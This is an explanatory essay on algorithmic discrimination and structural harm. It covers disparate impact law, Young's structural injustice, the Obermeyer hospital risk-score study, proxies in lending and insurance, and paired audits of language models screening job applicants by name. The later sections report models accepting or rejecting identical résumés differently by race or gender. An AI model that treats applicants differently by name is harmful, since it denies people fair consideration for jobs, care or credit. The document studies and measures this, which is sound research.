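# Algorithmic discrimination and structural harm from AI, and the case for guardrails before deployment

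## What algorithmic discrimination and structural harm are, and the case for acting early

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system, or the way people use it, leads to unjustified worse treatment of a group or worse outcomes for it. These systems rank job applicants, score borrowers, allocate medical care and flag benefit claims as possible fraud. Most make predictions by finding statistical patterns in records of past cases and applying them to new ones. Structural harm is a broader term for disadvantage that many decisions and institutions produce together and that no single decision explains. People often cite both ideas when arguing that companies and governments should test and constrain such systems before using them on people.

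### One rejected application

Derek Mobley is an African American man over forty who has suffered from anxiety and depression. He alleges in a lawsuit that screening tools from Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications, discriminated against him by race, age and disability (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). He says he was rejected at the screening stage for more than a hundred jobs, all of which he was qualified for. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied.

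According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judge thought one could plausibly infer automatic rejection on improper grounds from the number and timing of the rejections, together with the claim that Workday's systems rely on biased training data. That allowed the case to continue, but it did not establish what happened. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a commentary in the *Employee Relations Law Journal*, points out that the exchange of evidence has not yet tested whether software made the 1:50 decision at all. The court will hold a hearing in March 2027 on whether the case can proceed as a class action, as Columbus' BIN 1230 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

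In this case, Workday is the developer, the organisation that builds a system. The employers are deployers, the organisations that use it to make decisions about people. Mobley's race, age and disability are protected characteristics, traits for which the law forbids certain kinds of unequal treatment. In the United States, these also include colour, sex, religion, national origin, genetic history and military service, according to the UNC School of Government's *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration, Part 2* (2025).

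American law recognises two ways of discriminating on such grounds. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic, as when an employer instructs its software to reject everyone over forty. Disparate impact can occur without such an instruction, when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group more than others and either no legitimate need justifies it or a less harmful practice would have met the need. European and British lawyers similarly distinguish between direct and indirect discrimination.

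The Supreme Court first accepted disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*. The company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two written aptitude tests for any job above the lowest tier at its North Carolina plant. After generations of discrimination in the state's schools, Black applicants met these requirements far less often than white applicants, and the requirements were unrelated to job performance. The civil rights lawyer Chiraag Bains notes in *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) that the company introduced the tests on the day the new employment law took effect. The timing suggests a motive, but the Court did not need to establish one, because it held that the law also covered practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation."

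Courts now take such a claim in three steps. The person suing must identify a specific practice and show that it causes a substantial disparity. The employer may answer that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. If that answer holds, the person suing can still win by proving there is a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. The Congressional Research Service, in *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025), gives the example of a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall, which shuts out far more women than men. The employer replies that staff have to reach the top shelves, and the applicants reply that the employer could buy step stools.

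With software, the boundary between the two kinds of discrimination is harder to see, because a system can respond to a trait that is not among its inputs. An input that stands in for a protected characteristic is called a proxy. A hiring tool that never receives an applicant's age, for example, may still receive the year of his degree. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a statement of principles the White House published in 2022, describes a loan model that used education and employment history. The model was much more likely to charge graduates of historically Black colleges a higher price to refinance a student loan, even after researchers controlled for other credit-related factors. Removing race or sex from the data therefore does not stop a system from responding to them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) makes this point against the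 older doctrine of "fairness through unawareness."

### A disparity is not yet discrimination

Suppose a screening tool passes 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants. These percentages are selection rates, the share of each group that receives the favourable decision. The gap between them is a statistical disparity. American regulators treat a ratio below 80% as a rough sign of adverse impact, so the ratio here, 67%, is a reason to look further. But a court will not find an employer liable on the disparity alone. Bains explains that the right comparison is with the people who were qualified and available for the job, not with the population at large. The gap must also be too large to attribute to chance, and the challenged practice must have caused it. Even then, the employer may have a good justification for the practice.

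Outside the courtroom too, comparing rates between groups is not enough to show whether a system discriminates. A ranking may favour men because a larger share of the men than of the women in the pool hold a qualification that the job really requires. Ferrara notes that a simple comparison of rates would count this as unfair, and that forcing the rates together could make the system less useful. A system can also discriminate when the rates are equal. It might favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the biases cancel in the totals while individual members face a different standard from everyone else.

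Unequal effects also don't always have the same moral weight. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two policing systems. One uses cameras to detect crimes in progress or just committed, and recommends sending a patrol. The other forecasts crime from historical patterns. Both make errors that fall unevenly across demographic groups, and both operate in a society with a history of injustice. Yet the forecasts seem more troubling, and the paper attributes the difference to the evidence each system uses. A camera's report of a robbery is good evidence whatever the neighbourhood's history, but the old crime data are predictive only because past injustice shaped the patterns in them. Whether or not one accepts this test, the example shows that two systems with similar disparities can raise different moral objections.

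The two legal prohibitions can also conflict. In one Supreme Court case, a public employer threw out the results of a promotion exam because Black and Hispanic candidates had done worse on it. White candidates who had passed sued and won. The Court held that discarding the results because of race was itself disparate treatment, unless the employer had strong evidence that the exam's impact was unlawful. Anyone who adjusts an algorithm to narrow a racial gap has to take that ruling into account.

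### Harm without a culprit

A discrimination claim needs a defendant and a practice. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young was interested in cases with neither. According to Maeve McKeown's survey *Structural injustice*, Young popularized the term "structural injustice", though the idea has a long history.

In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Young (2003) tells the story of Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. She has to move because a developer has bought her apartment building to turn it into condominiums. She cannot afford to rent near the mall. An agent works hard to help her, but the decent places she can afford are a long bus ride from work, so she spends her savings on a car. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She finally settles for a small apartment forty-five minutes' drive from her job, but the landlord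 requires three months' rent as a deposit, which is the usual policy. She no longer has the money, and she and her children may become homeless.

Sandy's situation results from the ordinary conduct of many renters, buyers, lenders, developers and planners. Nobody in the story has cheated her or broken a law, and she has done nothing foolish. Young also rejects the explanation of bad luck, "like being struck by lightning," because anyone could predict that a city with this kind of housing market would leave some people in Sandy's position. Young defines structural injustices as harms that result from processes in which many people take part, often without being able to trace the effects of their own actions.

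Young contrasts this with what she calls the liability model of responsibility, which suits a single wrongful decision. If a landlord turns Sandy away because of her race, he has violated an acceptable norm. We can identify him, show that his act caused the harm, and hold him liable, and blaming him usually clears the other landlords. This model doesn't fit structural injustice, because the norms themselves are part of the problem and the process is ongoing, so there is no completed event to look back on. Young wanted to keep blame, which she thought indispensable for wrongs like redlining, banks' refusal to lend in certain neighbourhoods. But she wanted to add a second kind of responsibility, shared by everyone who takes part in the process, which consists mainly of working with others to change it.

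Critics of her account object that powerful people sometimes build an oppressive structure on purpose, so structure and culpable action are harder to separate than she suggested. Jonathan Wolff reports and accepts this objection in a chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024). He also distinguishes harm from injustice. When millions of shoppers move online, many shopkeepers suffer from a change that nobody planned, and people can reasonably dispute whether anyone has treated them unjustly. Wolff thinks the clearest case of injustice is a structure that worsens the position of a group that was already badly off. Calling a pattern of decisions a structural harm is therefore a weaker claim than calling it a structural injustice. Evidence can show that the pattern leaves a group worse off, but calling the result unjust takes a further moral argument.

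Automated decisions fit this picture easily. Suppose no employer wrongs a job applicant, but one company's software marks him down for a gap of some months in his employment, and another's marks him down a little more because the gap has grown. Each company might be able to show that such gaps predict something it has reason to care about. After two years he can hardly get an interview, and there is no particular decision for him to appeal. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) describes such chains, which can generate injustice without any blameworthy step. The paper nonetheless starts from the position that data scientists and decision-makers are responsible for the social consequences of their systems, which places responsibility on fewer people than Young did. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) gives the example of a school model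 that allocates fewer resources to pupils who have had few opportunities, whose low achievement then confirms its predictions. An evaluator who checks only today's error rate could miss this, so the paper proposes that evaluators judge the whole period over which the system distributes resources as well as the single decision.

### The argument for acting in advance

A guardrail is a design choice, test, limit or review meant to prevent a harm. The case for putting them in place before a system reaches the public is as follows.

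1. An automated system can discriminate although nobody who built it or uses it intends that.
2. The harm can spread widely, its victims often cannot see it, and it is hard to undo.
3. It damages public trust.
4. Tests before use can find discrimination, and developers and deployers can then reduce it.
5. Therefore developers and deployers should build in safeguards beforehand, and not wait for complaints.

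The argument for acting early is that discrimination can happen without a prejudiced person, so careful hiring and training of staff may not prevent it. Lawsuits may not be enough either, because victims cannot always detect the discrimination and get a court to reverse it. The argument also holds that the damage reaches beyond the people a system rejects, and that a workable remedy exists. Although advocates do not always say so, advance testing must do enough good to justify the expense, the delay and the loss of useful systems that never appear, and it must add something that suing afterwards would not.

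In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave the first systematic account of how computer systems come to be biased. They distinguished three sources of bias, summarised in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, none of which requires ill will. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, as when a hiring program reproduces a company's old preference for men. Technical bias comes from the constraints of the technology. For example, a program that lists equally good candidates alphabetically, ten to a screen, disadvantages people whose names come late in the alphabet. Emergent bias arises only in use, for instance when an employer applies a tool designed around one country's school system to graduates of another's.

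In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the law professor Sonia Katyal discusses how hard the harm can be to see. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a charge against Facebook over a tool that let employers show advertisements for jobs such as roofing and driving only to men. Its lawyers had trouble finding women to bring the complaint, because women who never saw the advertisements couldn't know they had missed them. Katyal added that an algorithm can produce discrimination instantly and on a massive scale, and that trade secrecy often shields it from scrutiny. She expected little from legislators, so she looked to companies for remedies, such as written statements of a system's likely impact on people. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), a study of practitioners' views, also addresses how hard the harm is to undo. One practitioner, discussing the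 scores that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, said that "once an algorithm mislabels someone, that label follows them."

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was a clear early official statement of most of these ideas. The White House published it in October 2022, under President Biden. Its section on discrimination covers unjustified "different treatment or impacts," so it includes both legal ideas, whether or not anyone meant harm. It cites NIST, the government's standards institute, on how bias in AI can "chip away at public trust." It also calls for testing automated systems before anyone sells or uses them.

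The work begins with what the Blueprint calls a proactive equity assessment, done when an organisation designs or buys a system. Developers and deployers review the data, its history, the needs of people with disabilities and the groups that the system might disadvantage. They check the inputs for proxies and remove any they find, or at least limit their weight. They then test for disparities on a broad set of measures, both before deployment and in the setting where the system operates. If they find a harmful disparity, they should compare several models and choose the one with the least adverse impact. If they cannot reduce the disparity adequately, they should reconsider using the system. They continue monitoring after release because the system may interact with inequalities that the earlier tests did not cover, a problem close to what Friedman and Nissenbaum meant by emergent bias. They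 record the results and their response in an impact assessment, which they publish whenever possible.

According to the Blueprint, some companies already tested their products for bias before launch and had changed or held back products because of the results. The Blueprint created no new legal duties and no penalty for ignoring its recommendations, and it described its expectations as a blueprint for later technical standards. It remains on an archived White House website, under a notice that the material is "frozen in time."

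## How prediction systems come to disadvantage groups

To build a prediction system, a developer turns a practical problem into a quantity that a computer can estimate, gathers records of past cases, chooses the inputs and fits a model. A deployer then uses the model's scores to make decisions. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) examined what can go wrong at each step and how American employment law would treat it. A prejudiced employer could exploit any of these steps, but Barocas and Selbst were mainly concerned with employers who mean no harm.

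### Choosing what to predict

An employer who wants software to find good employees must first define a good employee by something in the company's records, such as sales or length of service. This measure is called the target variable. Choosing it takes judgement, and the choice can favour one group over another even when every record is correct. If women leave a firm sooner because their managers treat them badly, a model that predicts length of service will rank women lower than a model that predicts sales would.

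The best-documented case comes from medicine. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide who should get them. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used commercial product of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Outside researchers usually see only such a product's outputs, but the team also had its inputs, its target variable and the patients' later medical records. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the study in their university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

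The sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used each patient's age, sex and insurance claims for one year, including diagnoses, drugs and costs, to produce a risk score for the next. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of scores for the programme, and asked the doctors of everyone above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

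The researchers then compared Black and white patients with the same score and found that, in effect, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at a given score.

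The gap arose because the developer had trained the software to predict medical costs, assuming that expensive patients are the ones who need care. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059, so a developer who checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions would have found little wrong. But Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of costs underestimates how ill Black patients are. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers pointed to other obstacles to care, such as transport, inflexible jobs and child care, and to distrust and bias in dealings between patients and doctors.

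To gauge the size of the effect, the team simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a hospital cannot know in advance, so the second figure is not the result of a corrected algorithm, although people often quote it as one.

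The team's other experiment better shows what a developer could achieve. They trained three new models on the same records, all without race, and changed only the target variable. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Target variable | Share of all costs these patients incurred | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black share of these patients |
|---|---|---|---|
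| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Any of the three choices would have been defensible, yet the Black share nearly doubles between the first row and the last. Switching from the first to the last made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones.

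Doctors could have corrected the scores, because they saw patients' records and influenced enrolment, but they corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

Obermeyer and colleagues had no connection with the manufacturer until they had finished their analysis. They then contacted the company, which repeated the work on 3,695,943 patients across the country and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. Together, the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the model's target with an index that combined health and cost, but kept its inputs and training process. This reduced the excess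 by 84%, to 7,758. These 2019 results came from stored data, so they don't show how many more Black patients later received care. At the time of publication, the collaborators still hoped to include an improved version in a future release. The experiment showed that a developer could remove most of a large disparity without giving the model anyone's race, although the researchers needed to know patients' race to discover the problem.

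### Learning from earlier decisions

The cost figures in the hospital's data were accurate but measured need poorly. A different problem arises when the recorded outcome, which programmers call the label, is someone's judgement. A model trained on a company's past hiring decisions learns to imitate the people who made them.

Amazon trained a recruiting tool on ten years of résumés from a mostly male workforce, and the tool came to favour men's résumés and penalise women's (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*). Sources told Reuters, which broke the story in 2018, that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers neutralised the terms they had found but could not be sure that the tool would not penalise others, and Amazon abandoned the project. The company said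 its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, although Reuters' sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations. The case illustrates the mechanism well, but Amazon published no error rates, so it does not show how much harm the tool did.

More records of the same kind would not have helped Amazon, because they would have carried the same preference. Obermeyer and colleagues list other fields with this weakness. Hiring systems may predict supervisors' ratings, which can reflect prejudice about race or sex. Policing systems predict recorded crime, which depends partly on whom the police were watching, and patrols based on those predictions then produce more such records. Employers who now screen applicants with language models face a related problem, since these models learn from enormous collections of text as well as from any one company's files.

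### Who is in the training data

A model also tends to make more mistakes about groups that appear rarely in its training data. The best-known demonstration is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces in photographs as male or female. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights suggests that a shortage of women and people of colour among the training images may explain such results. In 2019, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji tested the same companies' programs again and found that all three companies had released new versions with much lower error rates for darker-skinned women.

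Face recognition proper is a different task. The software calculates how similar two photographs are and treats them as pictures of the same person if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A false match occurs when it treats pictures of two different people as pictures of the same person. This could let a stranger through an identity check or put an innocent person on a list of suspects.

In 2019 NIST tested face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. NIST reported that false matches were often ten to more than a hundred times as common in some groups as in others. Some algorithms developed in China reversed the usual pattern for East Asian faces. This fits the idea that developers' training images matter. *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's current page on the subject, lists under-representation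 in those images as one possible cause of false matches.

Photography causes the opposite error, in which the software fails to recognise that two pictures show the same person. NIST's examples are poor lighting for people with dark skin and cameras not adjusted for very tall or very short people. Even if a developer trained the software on perfectly balanced images, the deployer would still have to deal with this problem.

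Face recognition has become far more accurate since 2019, but large differences between groups can remain. In the June 2026 talk *Face Recognition*, Grother presented NIST's results for an Innovatrics algorithm at a single fixed threshold. Among men aged 20 to 35, it falsely matched about one in 24,000 pairs of different men born in Poland, compared with about one in 1,550 for Ghana and one in 1,600 for Vietnam. All these rates are low, and other algorithms will have different ones. Still, a fifteenfold difference matters to anyone who uses one threshold for everybody, and NIST warns that the effect grows when software searches a large collection containing many people from the affected group. Biometric Update reported in *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* that gaps between groups are narrowing among the newest algorithms for estimating age from a photograph.

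### Why deleting race does not remove the disparity

The disparity arose even though the hospital software never received data on patients' race. Withholding race can even make a disparity worse, as a simple hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a bank's loan officers used to approve 60% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, although both groups were equally likely to repay. The town has two districts, North and South. Of 100 white applicants, 80 live in North and 20 in South. Of 100 Black applicants, 20 live in North and 80 in South. The loan officers ignored district. The bank now trains a model on their decisions, with race deleted and district as the only input.

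In North, the officers approved 48 white applicants and 6 Black applicants, or 54 out of 100. In South, they approved 12 white and 24 Black applicants, or 36 out of 100. The model therefore predicts a 54% chance of approval for an applicant from North and a 36% chance for one from South. If the bank lends to everyone whose predicted chance is above half, it approves all of North and none of South, which amounts to 80% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants. Although race is not an input to the model, the gap in approval rates has doubled from 30 percentage points to 60.

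District is a proxy here. The bank could delete that too, but real models have hundreds of inputs, and Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue that a model without the obvious proxies will use less obvious ones. This happens when race helps to predict the target and nothing else in the data directly captures the reason. Kusner and Loftus, in an article in the Stoyanovich and Wood reader, describe the dilemma this creates for the designers of a parole system. The designers might delete ethnicity and keep the number of previous offences, but biased policing may have inflated that number for some groups. Most data have a similar history, so the designers must either discard nearly everything or keep data they know to be biased.

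Evidence from car insurance suggests that the problem may be common. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, studied premiums quoted by 34 insurers in Illinois. Drivers in minority postcodes paid $34 to $158 a year more than drivers in white postcodes with comparable risk. To look for proxies, the study compared the weight of a pricing factor with and without race in the analysis. A large shift suggests that some of the factor's influence comes from its connection with race. Sixteen insurers exceeded the study's threshold for a substantial shift. The data describe postcodes rather than individual drivers, and the researchers had to estimate race, so they offer the figures as an illustration and not as a finding against any company.

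A model can also go wrong because an input is missing. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a government housing voucher and sixteen years of on-time rent payments, was refused an apartment after a poor score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. According to her lawsuit, which SafeRent settled, the score failed to account properly for vouchers, although they cover about 73% of the rent on average. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights explains that this omission hurt Black and Hispanic people most because they hold a disproportionate share of vouchers. Removing more inputs would not have helped Louis, because the score already lacked relevant information about her income.

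The law makes this harder for designers. A company must not consider a protected characteristic if it wants to avoid disparate treatment, but must consider it to avoid disparate impact, which Cofone calls a paradox in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*. The hospital study suggests a partial solution. The researchers used race to measure the disparity and then corrected the target variable, so the repaired model still did not use race to score patients.

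### Thresholds and prices

Much of the damage in the loan example came from the threshold. The model's estimates for the two districts, 54% and 36%, were not very far apart, but the bank's rule approved everyone in one district and rejected everyone in the other. If the bank had instead held a lottery in which each applicant's chance equalled the model's estimate, about 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants would have received loans. No bank would lend that way, but the comparison shows that the same model can produce a gap of 10 points or 60, depending on how the deployer uses the scores. A developer who tests the model without knowing the threshold can't tell which gap will result.

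In advertising, prices can have a similar effect. In a test published in 2019, the economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran an advertisement for careers in science and technology that they intended for men and women alike, but the delivery algorithm showed it to fewer women. According to Huang and Hooker's summary, competing advertisers had pushed up the price of reaching women, and the algorithm was optimising for the cheapest views. At hypothetical prices of five cents for a man's view and eight cents for a woman's, a budget of $1,000 buys 20,000 men's views or 12,500 women's, so an algorithm set to maximise views for the money will tend to show the advertisement to more men.

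The advertiser in Lambrecht and Tucker's test wanted women to see the job, whereas the Facebook tool in Katyal's account let employers exclude them. The disparity in the test also did not depend on a biased record of past decisions. It appeared only when the algorithm was bidding against other companies in a live market, so nobody could have found it by inspecting the advertisement or the advertiser's instructions. In 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, settled a Justice Department case over housing advertisements and agreed to build a system to reduce such differences between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who actually see it.

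### Better predictions with uneven gains

In all these cases, a developer or deployer might have done something better. Mortgage lending is a harder case because the gap between groups can widen even as predictions improve. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used American mortgage data to compare traditional statistical models of default with machine learning, which can fit more complicated patterns. Machine learning predicted default better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the change. In the study's simulated credit market, the differences in interest rates between groups increased.

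Suppose an old model assigns 100 white and 100 Black borrowers the same 5% risk of default. A more precise model divides the 200 equally into a low-risk class at 2% and a high-risk class at 8%, so the average is still 5%. If 60 of the white borrowers but only 40 of the Black borrowers fall in the low-risk class, white borrowers are more likely to get a better rate and Black borrowers a worse one, even though every estimate might be correct. Fuster and colleagues attributed most of the increased disparity to the new model's greater flexibility in fitting the relationship between borrowers' circumstances and default, rather than to its ability to infer race from the other inputs.

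People who accept all these figures can still disagree about whether the lender has discriminated. A lender may reasonably want to price risk accurately. The borrowers' finances may also reflect earlier discrimination in jobs and housing that the lender was not responsible for.

Barocas and Selbst foresaw that this difficulty would also arise in law. Hiring systems are designed to find patterns that predict job performance, so an employer may successfully defend a practice as job-related even where the pattern exists because of past discrimination. A rejected applicant could respond by proposing a less discriminatory alternative, like the new target for the hospital software, but she would probably need access to the model and its data to find one.

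They traced the difficulty to a tension between two theories of what discrimination law is for. The anticlassification theory holds that the law should stop decision-makers from sorting people by race or sex, while the antisubordination theory holds that it should undo the lower position of some groups. A mortgage model that ignores race and predicts default accurately may fully satisfy the first theory while worsening the inequality that the second is meant to address.

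## How language models treat people differently by name, gender and dialect

Developers built the hospital software and the mortgage models to make one prediction each and trained them on records of that outcome. An employer can now screen job applicants without choosing a target variable or collecting past hiring decisions. It can give a general-purpose language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, a job advertisement and a résumé and ask whether to interview the applicant. The answer can still depend on the applicant's name.

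### Where the differences come from

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. It learns grammar and facts this way, and also which names, jobs and qualities people tend to mention together. In the second stage, post-training, developers train it further on examples of good answers and often on people's ratings of its replies, partly to discourage prejudiced answers. Post-training can weaken the associations learned in the first stage, but it can also reverse them or add new ones.

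*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten openly available models before and after post-training. Each model chose between two candidates for a job, while the researchers varied the name and graduation year on one profile. Post-training raised callback rates for Black and female candidates by a little over one percentage point on average, but a few unusual models accounted for much of that rise. The effect on age was more consistent. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older candidates, and the average fall across all ten was 3.6 points. After post-training, every model preferred younger candidates to some degree.

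The wording of a request can also trigger bias. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked six small models to rate how well a job suited a candidate. Women got lower ratings when the advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", although the job titles changed along with the wording. Candidates who were not white got lower ratings when it included phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". The researchers stated each candidate's gender or race outright, and this label was the main cause of the differences. Real résumés seldom contain such a label, so the experiment shows that wording can trigger bias but gives weaker evidence of how often it does in practice.

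### The paired audit

If an employer interviews fewer Black applicants than white ones, an outsider cannot easily tell whether race affected the decisions, because the employer knows things about the applicants that the outsider does not. In a paired audit, a researcher avoids this problem by submitting applications that are alike except for a signal of group identity, usually the name, and comparing the decisions.

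Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, ran the best-known audit of this type on human employers. They took résumés that real job seekers had posted online, removed the names and contact details, and swapped the résumés between Boston and Chicago, replacing schools and employers with local ones. To choose new names, they searched Massachusetts birth certificates for first names much more common in one racial group than the other. To check these names, they showed résumés to people in public places in Chicago and asked what race they thought the applicant was. Maurice and Jerome failed the check because many people did not read them as Black names.

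The researchers answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements, typically with two stronger and two weaker résumés each. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding one, so they could attribute a large difference in callbacks to the names. *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021) quotes callback rates of 9.65% for white-sounding names and 6.45% for Black-sounding names, or about one callback per 10 applications and one per 15. A stronger résumé brought applicants with white-sounding names 30% more callbacks but helped those with Black-sounding names much less.

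Names can also suggest social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callbacks for each name with the education of mothers who had given their children that name, and found little relationship.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2021) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. They tried to send four pairs of applications for each job, with one Black and one white applicant in each pair (*A Discrimination Report Card*, 2023). Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of hearing from the employer by 2.1 percentage points. The effect varied widely between firms, and they identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5%.

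Auditing a language model is cheaper than auditing employers and allows a closer comparison. An employer would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, but a model that handles each request separately has no access to the earlier one, so researchers can submit exactly the same résumé under both.

### Fourteen models in the same test

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the design of Kline and colleagues to test fourteen language models from eight providers. They wrote four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. The researchers gave each model one applicant at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

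The calculation is easiest to follow for GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model and the only one in the study from 2023. It gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs, which therefore add nothing to the gap. In 953 pairs it accepted only the applicant with the white name, and in 443 only the applicant with the Black name. The gap in acceptance rates is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

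If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs with differing answers should split about evenly, with 698 on each side. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6.

Subtracting 1 is a small correction for working with whole numbers. Chance produces a value above 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so it is not a plausible explanation for 185.6. The four pairs that share each job posting are not fully independent, so Gao and colleagues recalculated the gap 2,000 times on random redraws of whole postings. In 95% of the redraws, the gap was between 1.82 and 2.43 points.

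The same calculation produced a very different result for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026. The split was 871 to 904, a gap of 0.14 points in favour of Black names, and the test value was about 0.6, well within the range expected by chance. In the table of all fourteen models, a positive gap favours white or male names and a negative gap favours Black or female names.

| Model | Only white name accepted | Only Black name accepted | Race gap in points (95% interval) | Gender gap in points |
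|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 (+1.82 to +2.43) | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (−0.48 to +0.21) | +0.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 428 | 467 | −0.16 (−0.40 to +0.07) | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 (−0.61 to +0.27) | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 (−0.73 to +0.02) | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) | −0.03 |
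| Grok-4.1-fast | 786 | 881 | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) | not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | 381 | 527 | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 404 | 571 | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 543 | 792 | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 |
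| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 |

None of the thirteen models from 2024 onwards significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, although the results for Gemini and Grok are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models past neutrality, then back towards it as companies refined their methods. That is plausible, but the comparison includes only one earlier model, and Bone and colleagues found that post-training had only a small and uneven effect on race. Gao and colleagues regard a preference for Black names as a failure of equal treatment, just like the older preference for white names.

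GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of all applicants, including roughly 92% of those with white names and 90% of those with Black names. The ratio between these two rates is about 98%, well above the 80% threshold that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment the ratio was 67%. But GPT-3.5-turbo still rejected applicants with Black names about a quarter more often than applicants with white names, which the ratio of acceptance rates doesn't show.

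A gap near zero can also hide many differences within individual pairs. GPT-oss-120b gave the two applicants different answers in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total, but the differences almost cancelled out. Some of these applicants may have lost an interview because of their particular name, and others because of random variation, since models can answer the same request differently even on their least random setting. Separating the two causes would require repeating identical requests.

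### Why other studies find the opposite

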